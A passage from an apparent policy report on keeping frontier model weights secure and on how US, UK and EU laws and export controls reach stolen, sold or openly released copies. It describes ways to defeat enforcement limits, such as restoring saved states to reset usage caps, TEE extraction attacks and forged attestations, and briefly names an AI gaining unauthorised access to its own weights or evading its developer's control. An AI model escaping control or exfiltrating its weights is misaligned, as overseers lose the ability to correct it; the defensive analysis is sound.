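7. A chemist sends a question. The program checks the daily total, runs the model, filters the answer and returns it.

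If an engineer at the second company deletes the filter, the program's hash changes and the key server won't release the key the next time the program starts.

### A thief with only the encrypted file

A thief who copies the file from the second company's disks gets 1.4 terabytes of apparently random data. If the key is 256 bits long, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a billion computers that each tried a trillion keys per second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to try them all. The thief can't fine-tune the model either, because fine-tuning has to start from readable weights.

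The thief could load the file onto genuine approved hardware and request the key. A well-designed key server would also check which customer is making the request. Even without that check, the thief would get the model with the filter and the cap still in place.

A thief who can't decrypt stolen weights can still keep the file and wait. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Someone may steal the key in five years, or find a flaw in the encryption. A developer should therefore treat the theft of an encrypted file as serious, particularly if the model will still be dangerous years later.

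In the earlier formula for theft, q was the probability that the weights get out. With encryption, the probability that matters is s, the chance that someone obtains *readable* weights, and the overall risk is at most:

(1 − s) × (the highest R(W, E) on approved machines) + s × (the highest R(m(W), E) within the holder's budget)

Encryption helps by making s smaller than q but, like the cap on outgoing data, leaves the second risk unchanged.

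### Which limits can travel this way

The approved program can include a filter, a usage counter, a log and a list of permitted tools, but it can't ensure that the computer has no network cable. An attestation describes the chips and software, not the room they are in. The second company can pass the program's answers to any other computer, and it can build scaffolding outside protected memory that sends the model thousands of questions. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists network connections between applications among the things its design does not protect.

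A daily usage cap is much weaker if the operator can reset or copy the counter that enforces it. An operator might save the machine's state in the morning, use up the daily allowance, then restore the saved state and start again. Or it might run ten copies of the machine, each with its own allowance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies protection against restored states and cloned machines as something AI governance would need from hardware.

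The approved program must also be secure. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that a matching hash shows only that the expected software is running. If that software has a function for exporting the weights, attestation will still succeed.

A regulator could also tie the key to safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which protected hardware runs a test on a model and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A key server could then release keys only for models that had passed. A fine-tuned version would have a different hash and need its own test.

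Privacy makes monitoring harder. In the on-premises arrangement that NVIDIA promotes, the model's developer never sees the customer's questions or the answers. That privacy is a good reason for a hospital to use the arrangement, but it prevents the developer from looking for suspicious patterns as it would on its own service. Any monitoring has to happen inside the protected program, under rules that both the developer and the customer have accepted.

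### Licences that expire and chips with built-in limits

If a developer released a key just once, it couldn't later withdraw permission to run the model. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, therefore requires the program to renew its permission at set intervals, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If the program fails to do so, it must stop answering and erase its key. With a one-day interval, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability on Monday could stop every lawful copy by Tuesday. This depends on a clock that the operator can't turn back, and it is awkward for customers who want no outside connection.

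Other proposals put limits into the chips themselves, whatever model they run. One is for a chip to confirm its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds shows that the chip is no farther away than:

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the owner would have to extract its signing key and let another machine answer.

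A chip could also count its operations and stop when it has used up an allowance. It could exchange data at full speed only with chips on a list, which would keep an owner from combining small purchases into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Or it could need a new signed licence every month to keep working. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combine some of these ideas. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses FlexHEG as one way to base AI governance on hardware.

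These limits would restrict a large training run more than the use of a stolen model. A listed group of eight accelerators might be too small to train a leading model but could still run the 1.4-terabyte one. A thief with readable weights could also use older chips that have none of these features. Encrypting the weights prevents this by tying them to chips that have the features.

### Encrypting each weight separately

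Another approach builds the lock into the numbers. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, derive a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ from one master key. They combine the bits of the weight and its key with an exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, and then replace the result using a fixed substitution table S:

locked weight = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

To unlock the weight, the program reverses the substitution and applies the same key again:

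wᵢ = S⁻¹[locked weight] ⊕ kᵢ

For example, if eight bits of a weight are 10110010 and the key is 01100110, the exclusive-or gives 11010100. The table from the standard AES cipher replaces this with 01001000. The file still contains a number in that position, so the model still runs, but it calculates with the wrong value.

The researchers locked three small image classifiers and tried 100 wrong keys on each. With a wrong key, the classifiers did no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning the locked weights on a tenth of the training images also failed to repair them. An attacker with those images would do better to train a new classifier on them. Training a new leading language model would be far more expensive, so a lock would be more useful there.

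The largest of the three classifiers had 1.25 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than two million times as many. Unlocking also slowed the largest classifier more noticeably than the other two, although dedicated hardware might reduce the slowdown. A customer who knows the master key can unlock every weight and save the result, so the scheme needs hardware that uses the key without revealing it, and such hardware has most of the same problems as protected memory.

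In the original Deep-Lock experiments, nobody could usefully *run* a locked model without the key, so publishing one would be much like publishing any encrypted file. Policy writers have sometimes described Deep-Lock differently. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), for example, suggests that it might let developers publish models that only authorised users could *modify*.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes a newer variant in which the key is a small set of the model's most influential weights. A leaked copy of the model performs badly without them, and an authorised user can update the model by changing only the key. The security analysis assumes that the key is stored safely and doesn't cover attackers who exploit knowledge of how the method chooses those weights.

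A lock that only restricts modification would suit open release better. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces parts of a model with deeper networks that produce nearly the same outputs but need more computing resources to fine-tune. Anyone can still copy, inspect and run the model without a key. In the paper's tests, attackers who knew how the defence worked could not undo this increase. Other researchers have often broken defences trained into the weights, so this result needs independent testing.

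### Watermarks and fingerprints

Developers can also mark a model so that they can recognise it later. A watermark might be a hidden pattern in the weights or in the text the model writes. A fingerprint might be an unusual answer that the model gives only when prompted with a secret phrase. If a developer suspects that a website's new model is a copy of its own, it can look for the mark. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer may also learn whose copy leaked.

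None of this limits what the model can do, which is the reason Alam and colleagues give for wanting a lock instead of a watermark. Tse and colleagues add that marks make anonymous misuse harder, even though people can evade them. A mark is also useless until somebody outside the thief's organisation sees the model or its output. A court might use a fingerprint to prove that a company is running a stolen model, but a fingerprint would do little against a spy agency that keeps the model to itself.

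### Keys, backups and the people who run the server

The scheme protects only encrypted copies of the weights. Training normally leaves readable copies on the developer's machines, and a forgotten backup of those would make the rest of the system pointless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copies once the encrypted version is ready or training the model inside protected hardware. The second option would keep even the developer's own staff from accessing the weights.

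The key server is just as important. If it belongs to a cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can add their own machine to the approved list and decrypt the model. Anyone allowed to edit the list can do the same, so an inspector needs to check who can edit it as well as who knows the key. A developer can instead run the server on its own machine, but it must then build the server securely and keep it reachable over a network. The strictest option, which is also hard to engineer, is to generate and keep the key inside protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

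Old software is also a risk. If the first company finds a bug in version 3 of its serving program and releases version 4, it has to remove version 3 from the list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the bug.

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 mean for an owner of the machine

Manufacturers designed protected hardware mainly to resist hostile software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) links this to the way the hardware is sold. Usually a chip maker and a cloud operator sell it together, and the operator guards the building. But the second company in the chemistry case has its own building and can open its own servers.

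In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory using a device fitted to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt their memory and concludes that a fix requires hardware changes. Both attacks require physical access, so they are much harder to carry out in a guarded data centre than in the attacker's own server room. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports recovering a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using only software, without physical access.

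An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key may not need to attack the model's memory. They could forge a report that describes approved hardware, send it from an ordinary computer and receive the key that decrypts the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from a chip. The developer can stop accepting that chip once it learns of the theft, but by then the attacker may have decrypted weights that run anywhere.

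NVIDIA does not claim that its accelerators are protected against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a commercial service, lists attacks through deep physical access as a remaining risk.

A developer that sends encrypted weights to many customers could make a leak more likely than if it kept them on its own servers. If 100 customers each had an independent 1% chance per year of extracting the weights, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 63%. The developer could reduce this risk by approving only machines in data centres run by a third party, where the customer controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware. If a customer insists on keeping the machines in its own building, encryption would make extracting the weights harder but would not guarantee their security.

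### What companies have deployed

Leading models already run on customers' premises. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of Google's Gemini Flash models on customers' own hardware. Google already offered Gemini on disconnected machines that it supplies. NVIDIA says its protected hardware lets the Gemini models run in an environment that keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted.

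Speed is no longer a major obstacle. NVIDIA reports that protected models answer at up to 98% of normal speed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites an overhead below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

Model size is a harder problem. The 1.4-terabyte model needs at least eight accelerators, and the connections between them carry sensitive data too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those connections out of their design. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the first general release of its reference design supported H100 and H200 accelerators mostly one at a time, with one mode for several H100s. NVIDIA says its technology has since reached its third generation, so support for large models may improve quickly.

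The evidence that these products can enforce safety limits is weaker than the evidence that they can keep secrets. Companies sell them to protect trade secrets and customers' data, which a system can do without any cap or filter. OPAQUE says it has tested its key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But Pogorelec found that the public demonstration runs in a single ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and that its 91 checks test the logic but not the hardware. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed protected computing for model weights as something for laboratories and governments to implement. Later that year, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated parameter-level encryption or key management on the accelerator at the scale of leading models.

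### Open release and the power of the key holder

Encryption is useful against theft and in a sale because in both cases the developer wants to decide who uses the model. It could also keep a safety condition in force after a sale if someone other than the buyer kept the key server. But in a bankruptcy like Character.AI's, the server might be for sale too, and whoever bought it could approve a program without filters. If nobody kept the server running, every lawful copy would stop working at its next renewal.

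Open release is meant to let people run, study and change a model without asking anyone. A developer could publish an encrypted file and give the key to every approved computer, but users would lose most of those freedoms, and a student with an ordinary laptop couldn't run the model. As a compromise, Özcan and colleagues propose sandboxes in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its raw weights, though this is no longer open release.

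The holder of the key gains lasting power over everyone who uses the model. OPAQUE's platform chief told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer", and NVIDIA advertises that the provider keeps "exclusive control" of weights on a customer's premises. A government might move a foreign model onto servers within its borders to depend less on the developer, but the developer, or the developer's own government, can still switch the model off by declining to renew the licence. The chip maker also has power, because every key server relies on the chip maker's signatures to recognise genuine hardware.

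A developer and its customers could divide that power by splitting the key among three parties, such as the developer, the customer's government and an independent body, so that any two could release it. No party could then unlock the model or cut off a customer alone. However, any two could agree to drop the safety limits, and all three would still depend on the chip maker's signatures.

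## What AI safety laws and bills attach their limits to

Different AI safety laws attach duties to a running service, a model, every copy of a model, or the company that trained it. This choice determines who still has a duty once the weights leave the developer's servers.

Two of the main laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, are in force in December 2026. Three prominent bills are not in force: the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the UK, and Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

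| Law or bill | Status | What its main duties attach to | After a theft | After an open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | A large company's hosted service | The company can stop only its own instances | Probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | The developer and the copies it controls | The shutdown duty doesn't reach the stolen copy | The shutdown duty doesn't reach downloads, but the developer must consider modified copies before release |
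| UK bill (draft) | Bill | Anyone in the UK who builds or runs a banned system | Running the copy is a crime, and a conviction leads to its destruction | The same applies to each user in the UK |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Every copy of a banned system, through a ban on possession | The thief breaks the ban | Each person who downloads the model breaks the ban |
| EU AI Act | In force, though some rules for high-risk systems start later | The model's provider and, separately, those who supply or use systems | The provider keeps its duties | Security duties end under the Code of Practice |
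| SB 53 | In force | The company that trained the model | The company must report the theft only if it leads to death or injury | The duty to describe security for the weights ends |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident involving its models and Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing, at cloud prices, to develop.

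A company has duties only if it meets three conditions. It must operate such a system, or a product that includes one. It must offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or an "other similar mechanism". It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would write rules on deployment limits, requiring these companies to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the system. It would also consider requiring milder limits, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power or returning to an earlier version.

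The bill is less clear about stolen copies. The company must be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity". If this means only the system the company operates, an off switch on its own servers is enough. But it could also mean the model wherever it runs, and then the company would have to be able to stop a thief's copy too. Encrypted weights with expiring licences might make that possible, but only until the thief decrypted the weights. The first reading seems more natural, because the bill's three conditions describe a service and two of the four required powers concern users' accounts and access. The department's rules could settle the question.

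The bill also treats theft of a model's weights by a person differently from theft by the AI itself. A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days, such as an AI pursuing an unintended goal and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An employee leaving with the weights on a portable drive is not, on its own, a covered incident.

If the thief later used the copy to cause $100 million in damage, the attack might become one, because the bill covers destructive conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend, and the developer did not intend the attack even though the thief did. The department could then order the developer to act, but the developer could shut down only its own instances, which were not involved in the attack.

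After a shutdown order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks, for example by inspecting the site. Investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong, and the company would need them to restart the service. But the preserved weights could still be stolen, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. A company that disobeys an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

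A company that only publishes weights probably has no duties under the Kill Switch Act, because a download is not much like a hosted service and a free download earns nothing. However, the department must update the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it might try to include such companies later. If a developer both published a model and earned $500 million by hosting it, an order could shut down the hosted service while every downloaded copy kept running. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open model would also need an off switch, but only for its own service.

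The revenue condition could create a gap after a sale. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion from a model in 2026 and sells it in January 2027 to a company that has never earned anything from it. The buyer has no qualifying revenue for 2026, so it might have no duties until 2028, even if it runs the same service for the same customers.

The bill also has little time left. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

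### SB 1047 and copies the developer controls

SB 1047 was clearer about stolen copies. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, as well as the model and all its derivatives if they were "controlled by a developer". The shutdown duty therefore did not cover stolen or downloaded copies. Open-source developers had feared that earlier versions of the bill would require them to switch off models on strangers' computers.

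SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more computing than this, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties for it.

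The developer had to consider, before release and while it could still decide not to publish, what others could do to its model with a large but limited amount of fine-tuning. This comes close to setting a budget B in the earlier formal definition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected partly because it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wanted the law's limits to depend more on deployment.

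### The UK bill and the destruction of copies

ControlAI drafted the UK bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under a procedure that lets backbenchers briefly make the case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November.

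Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the May draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability". An MP can introduce this kind of bill with only a title and publish the full text later, so Sobel could have changed other clauses.

The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally develops, deploys or operates one in the UK commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. This includes a thief who runs a stolen copy and a member of the public who runs a downloaded one. Possessing a copy without running it is not an offence in itself.

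Under the UK draft, a court that convicts someone of one of these offences must order the forfeiture of the weights, training data, source code and hardware relevant to the crime, along with "any copy, derivative, or backup". It must then order their destruction, unless investigators need to keep something as evidence. The draft also lets ministers order someone to preserve evidence during an investigation. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires a company to keep the weights after a shutdown.

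The order reaches copies that an off switch doesn't, but only if officials can find them. It also requires a conviction, which may take years, while someone can copy the file in hours. "Derivative" probably includes a fine-tuned version of the model, but it is less clear whether it includes a student model trained by distillation.

The draft's offences apply only when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the UK. A thief who moved a British developer's model to a server in another country and ran it entirely from there would not break this law by running it. A British court could order the copy destroyed but would need foreign help to enforce the order. Preventing the file from leaving the UK is a matter for export law.

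Before any conviction, ministers could tell a person to suspend an activity or stop using particular equipment. They could also issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months, even to someone who had broken no rule, if a dangerous ability in that person's AI system was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. Like the American shutdown order, these powers require a known person to instruct.

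### Training precautions in the UK draft

The draft also requires limits on the model itself. Ministers would have to make rules for developers about four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to filter relevant material out of their training data and avoid rewarding these skills during training. They would also have to manage other abilities that could easily carry over into these four.

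If the precautions worked, they would limit the model itself. But the draft mainly regulates how a developer trains its model, and doesn't require the developer to show how much fine-tuning the finished model can withstand. A developer could follow every rule and still produce a model that someone with the weights could retrain in an afternoon.

The draft covers retraining by treating activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills as the crime of facilitating the development of superintelligence. The maximum sentence is also life in prison. Someone in Manchester who fine-tuned a published model to break into computers on its own could therefore be prosecuted, even if the result was far from superintelligent. Intending to use the model for something useful would not be a defence.

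The draft's penalty for ignoring the training precautions cites the wrong subsection. It sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), which covers how often ministers must review their risk assessment, but the offence is in section 13(9). Parliament would have to correct the reference for courts to apply the fine without argument.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government refused. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks.

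Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a limit that applies to data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes amending a separate cyber security bill to let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. A shutdown could stop a stolen copy of a model as well as the developer's own, if officials knew which data centre was running it. It would also stop everything else in the building that shared the same power or network.

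### Possession and models that are easy to modify

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take a broader approach to copies. Their summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

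The words about modification would stop a developer from relying on weak limits in the weights. If a few hours of fine-tuning would restore a banned ability, the model would be illegal before anyone fine-tuned it. This again resembles the formal definition, where B would be the highest budget that still counts as "easy", but Sanders and Casar give no figure in their summary. An attack costing $136, like the one on the *Deep Ignorance* models, would surely be easy. One costing $13,600 would be easy for a company but perhaps not for a student. It is also unclear whether adding a scaffold modifies a "system" or creates a new one.

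It is uncertain whether the bill introduced on 23 September 2026 contains this wording. The summary came before the introduction, and two news reports describe the bill's definition without the wording. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, mentions systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, refers to systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The reporters may have shortened the definition.

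Another part of the introduced bill is at least as important for copies. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the abilities to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions.

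Everyone who has a copy of the model breaks a ban on possession, including the thief, the buyer, each person who downloads it and the developer that still has the original. However, a defendant might argue that an unused file does not "display" anything, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them.

The bill could apply very widely. Reason, which opposes it, points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research, both of which are on the list. If an open model has either ability, thousands of people might have a banned system on their computers. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations and include up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

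The bill would impose other duties on companies. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and that companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems. Removing an ability from a finished model is difficult, according to research on unlearning, and the department would first have to find the copies of the model.

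Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a much shorter bill for the next Congress, aimed at AI that improves AI.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's 2025 proposal for an American regulator places duties on three kinds of business. A developer would need a training licence for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its application would have to include plans for managing risks and shutting down dangerous systems. A cloud provider or data centre with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence and have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities.

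The third licence would be for companies that build applications on a licensed model. They would have to state the application's purpose and sector. The regulator would use this licence to check that modified models still complied, particularly if the changes made them more capable. An application would get automatic approval if it was very similar to an approved one and not significantly more capable.

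This fills part of the gap that fine-tuning creates. If the second company in the chemistry case had bought the model lawfully and trained it further, it would have to return to the regulator with the new version, but a thief would not apply for a licence. After an open release, every business that used the model for an application might need a licence too, although most would probably get automatic approval.

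The compute licence could still affect some thieves, because it requires data centres to check their customers. A thief who rented eight accelerators from a large cloud provider might have to show identification, but one who owned them would not. Eight accelerators are also well below the licensing threshold, which would take 50 to reach if each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

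The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. Recital 97, part of the law's explanatory introduction, states that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. This distinction is close to the one between a model's weights and a deployment.

The rules for systems include many deployment limits. Article 14, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee and interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar. If another company builds its own recruitment software on the same model, that software is a new system and needs its own way for people to interrupt it. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

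The rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market. All providers have documentation and copyright duties, with some exceptions for open models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

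These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider has to consider risks from the use of its model as well as from its own servers, so its duties go beyond providing an off switch. These duties do not pass automatically to everyone who has a copy. A criminal who ran stolen weights for business purposes might count as a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses a system professionally. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, would apply to that person. The original provider would still have the duty to test the model and reduce systemic risk.

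### Modified and openly released models in the EU

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider of it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and the original has systemic risk, it can use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

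This threshold is far above what most attacks need. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Computing for the same model rises roughly in proportion to the text, so the researchers would have had to train about 600 times longer to reach a third of the original computing. Someone who removes a model's refusals in ten minutes stays far below the threshold and doesn't become a provider. SB 1047 would have set a similar boundary for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, since a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁵. But it would have expressly required the original developer to consider modifications below the boundary.

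Article 53 of the Act exempts providers from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open model must still assess and reduce its risks. According to Recital 112, the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out after an open-source release. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not affect copies already downloaded.

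The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its security commitment, a company that signs must protect a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until the model's parameters are publicly available for download or the company has securely deleted them. A model is exempt from the start if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

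Theft alone doesn't end the commitment, so a company whose model has leaked to one criminal group must still protect its own copies. The wording doesn't specify who has to make the weights public for the commitment to end. If the thieves posted them online, the developer could argue that its security duty for that model had ended.

Some of the code's other commitments come closer to requiring limits in the model. A company's safety measures must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. The same model might therefore be acceptable as a hosted service with good filters but not as a download. The code doesn't set a common standard for how much attacker effort the measures must withstand, so each company has to justify its own judgement to the EU's AI Office. The company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model,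 including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

Companies can refuse to sign the code and show compliance in another way. Meta, which had released many of its models openly, declined to sign it in July 2025.

### SB 53 and unreleased weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is much less demanding than SB 1047 and has no shutdown requirement. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those whose total annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. The Kill Switch Act also uses a $500 million threshold but counts only revenue from the AI system.

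These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, such as RAND's SL3, so a developer could meet this requirement by publicly describing fairly weak protection. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

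The requirement to describe how weights are protected covers only unreleased weights, so it no longer applies once the developer publishes them. The developer still has to publish information about the model when releasing it, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Those risks include the model evading the control of its developer or user, and harm from other people's use of it, such as a biological weapon attack.

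The reporting rule is narrower than the one in the EU code. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a leading model and nobody was hurt, this part of the law would not require a report.

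SB 53 also places its duties on the company that trained the model. A buyer that had never trained a model on this scale would not become a frontier developer just by acquiring the weights. If the second company in the chemistry case bought the model and ran it without modifying it, SB 53 would not require it to publish a framework, describe its security or report an accident.

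## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

Export law applies to particular items, whereas safety laws usually place duties on a type of company or service. Once a government controls an item, anyone who holds it may need permission to pass it on, even if they had no part in making it. Governments developed these rules for items such as machine tools and technical drawings, which change hands many times, so the rules could suit a file of weights better than a law written for developers.

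### Four ways to export a model

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. If the first company in the chemistry case were American and its model needed a licence for every foreign destination, the regulations would apply to four kinds of transaction.

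| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | The company sends the weights to a customer in Germany |
| Re-export | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | The customer copies the weights to a server in Singapore |
| In-country transfer | Changing who uses the item, or for what, within one foreign country | The customer sells its copy to another German company |
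| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States | The company gives the weights to an engineer in California who is an Indian citizen on a work visa |

The controls also cover re-export and in-country transfer, so they still apply when a copy passes from one holder to the next. The German customer needs American permission to pass the weights on, even though it didn't train the model and may have no office in the United States.

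The law treats a deemed export as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

A licence can have conditions. The government could let the German customer have the weights only if it kept the network block and the daily cap, and could require the same of any later buyer. These would still be deployment limits, so each new holder would need to set them up again, but each would have a duty to do so.

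Under the regulations, sending end-to-end encrypted technology is not an export if the sender meets certain conditions, including not deliberately storing it in countries such as China or Russia. Sharing the key, knowing that this will release the technology, requires the same permission as sending the technology itself. So if a developer sends encrypted weights to an approved machine abroad, the export might not happen until the developer's key server releases the key.

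### The 2025 control on unpublished weights

The United States briefly had a control written for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a new entry on the control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies outside the United States that trained such models on advanced American chips would also have needed American permission to export the weights to certain countries, including China, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2025).

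The control applied to the weights, so a company could have violated it by emailing the weights but not by using the model to answer a customer's question. It did not restrict what the model could do for the person who received it, so a licensed buyer in an approved country could have removed the model's refusals without exporting anything.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. The Harvard Law Review essay and the department's press release say BIS rescinded the rule, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

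### Why control ends at open release

Section 734.7 of the American export regulations excludes most technology and software that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, for example from a public website. Harvard Law Review compares this exclusion to an exception for "informational materials" in American sanctions law and traces both to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

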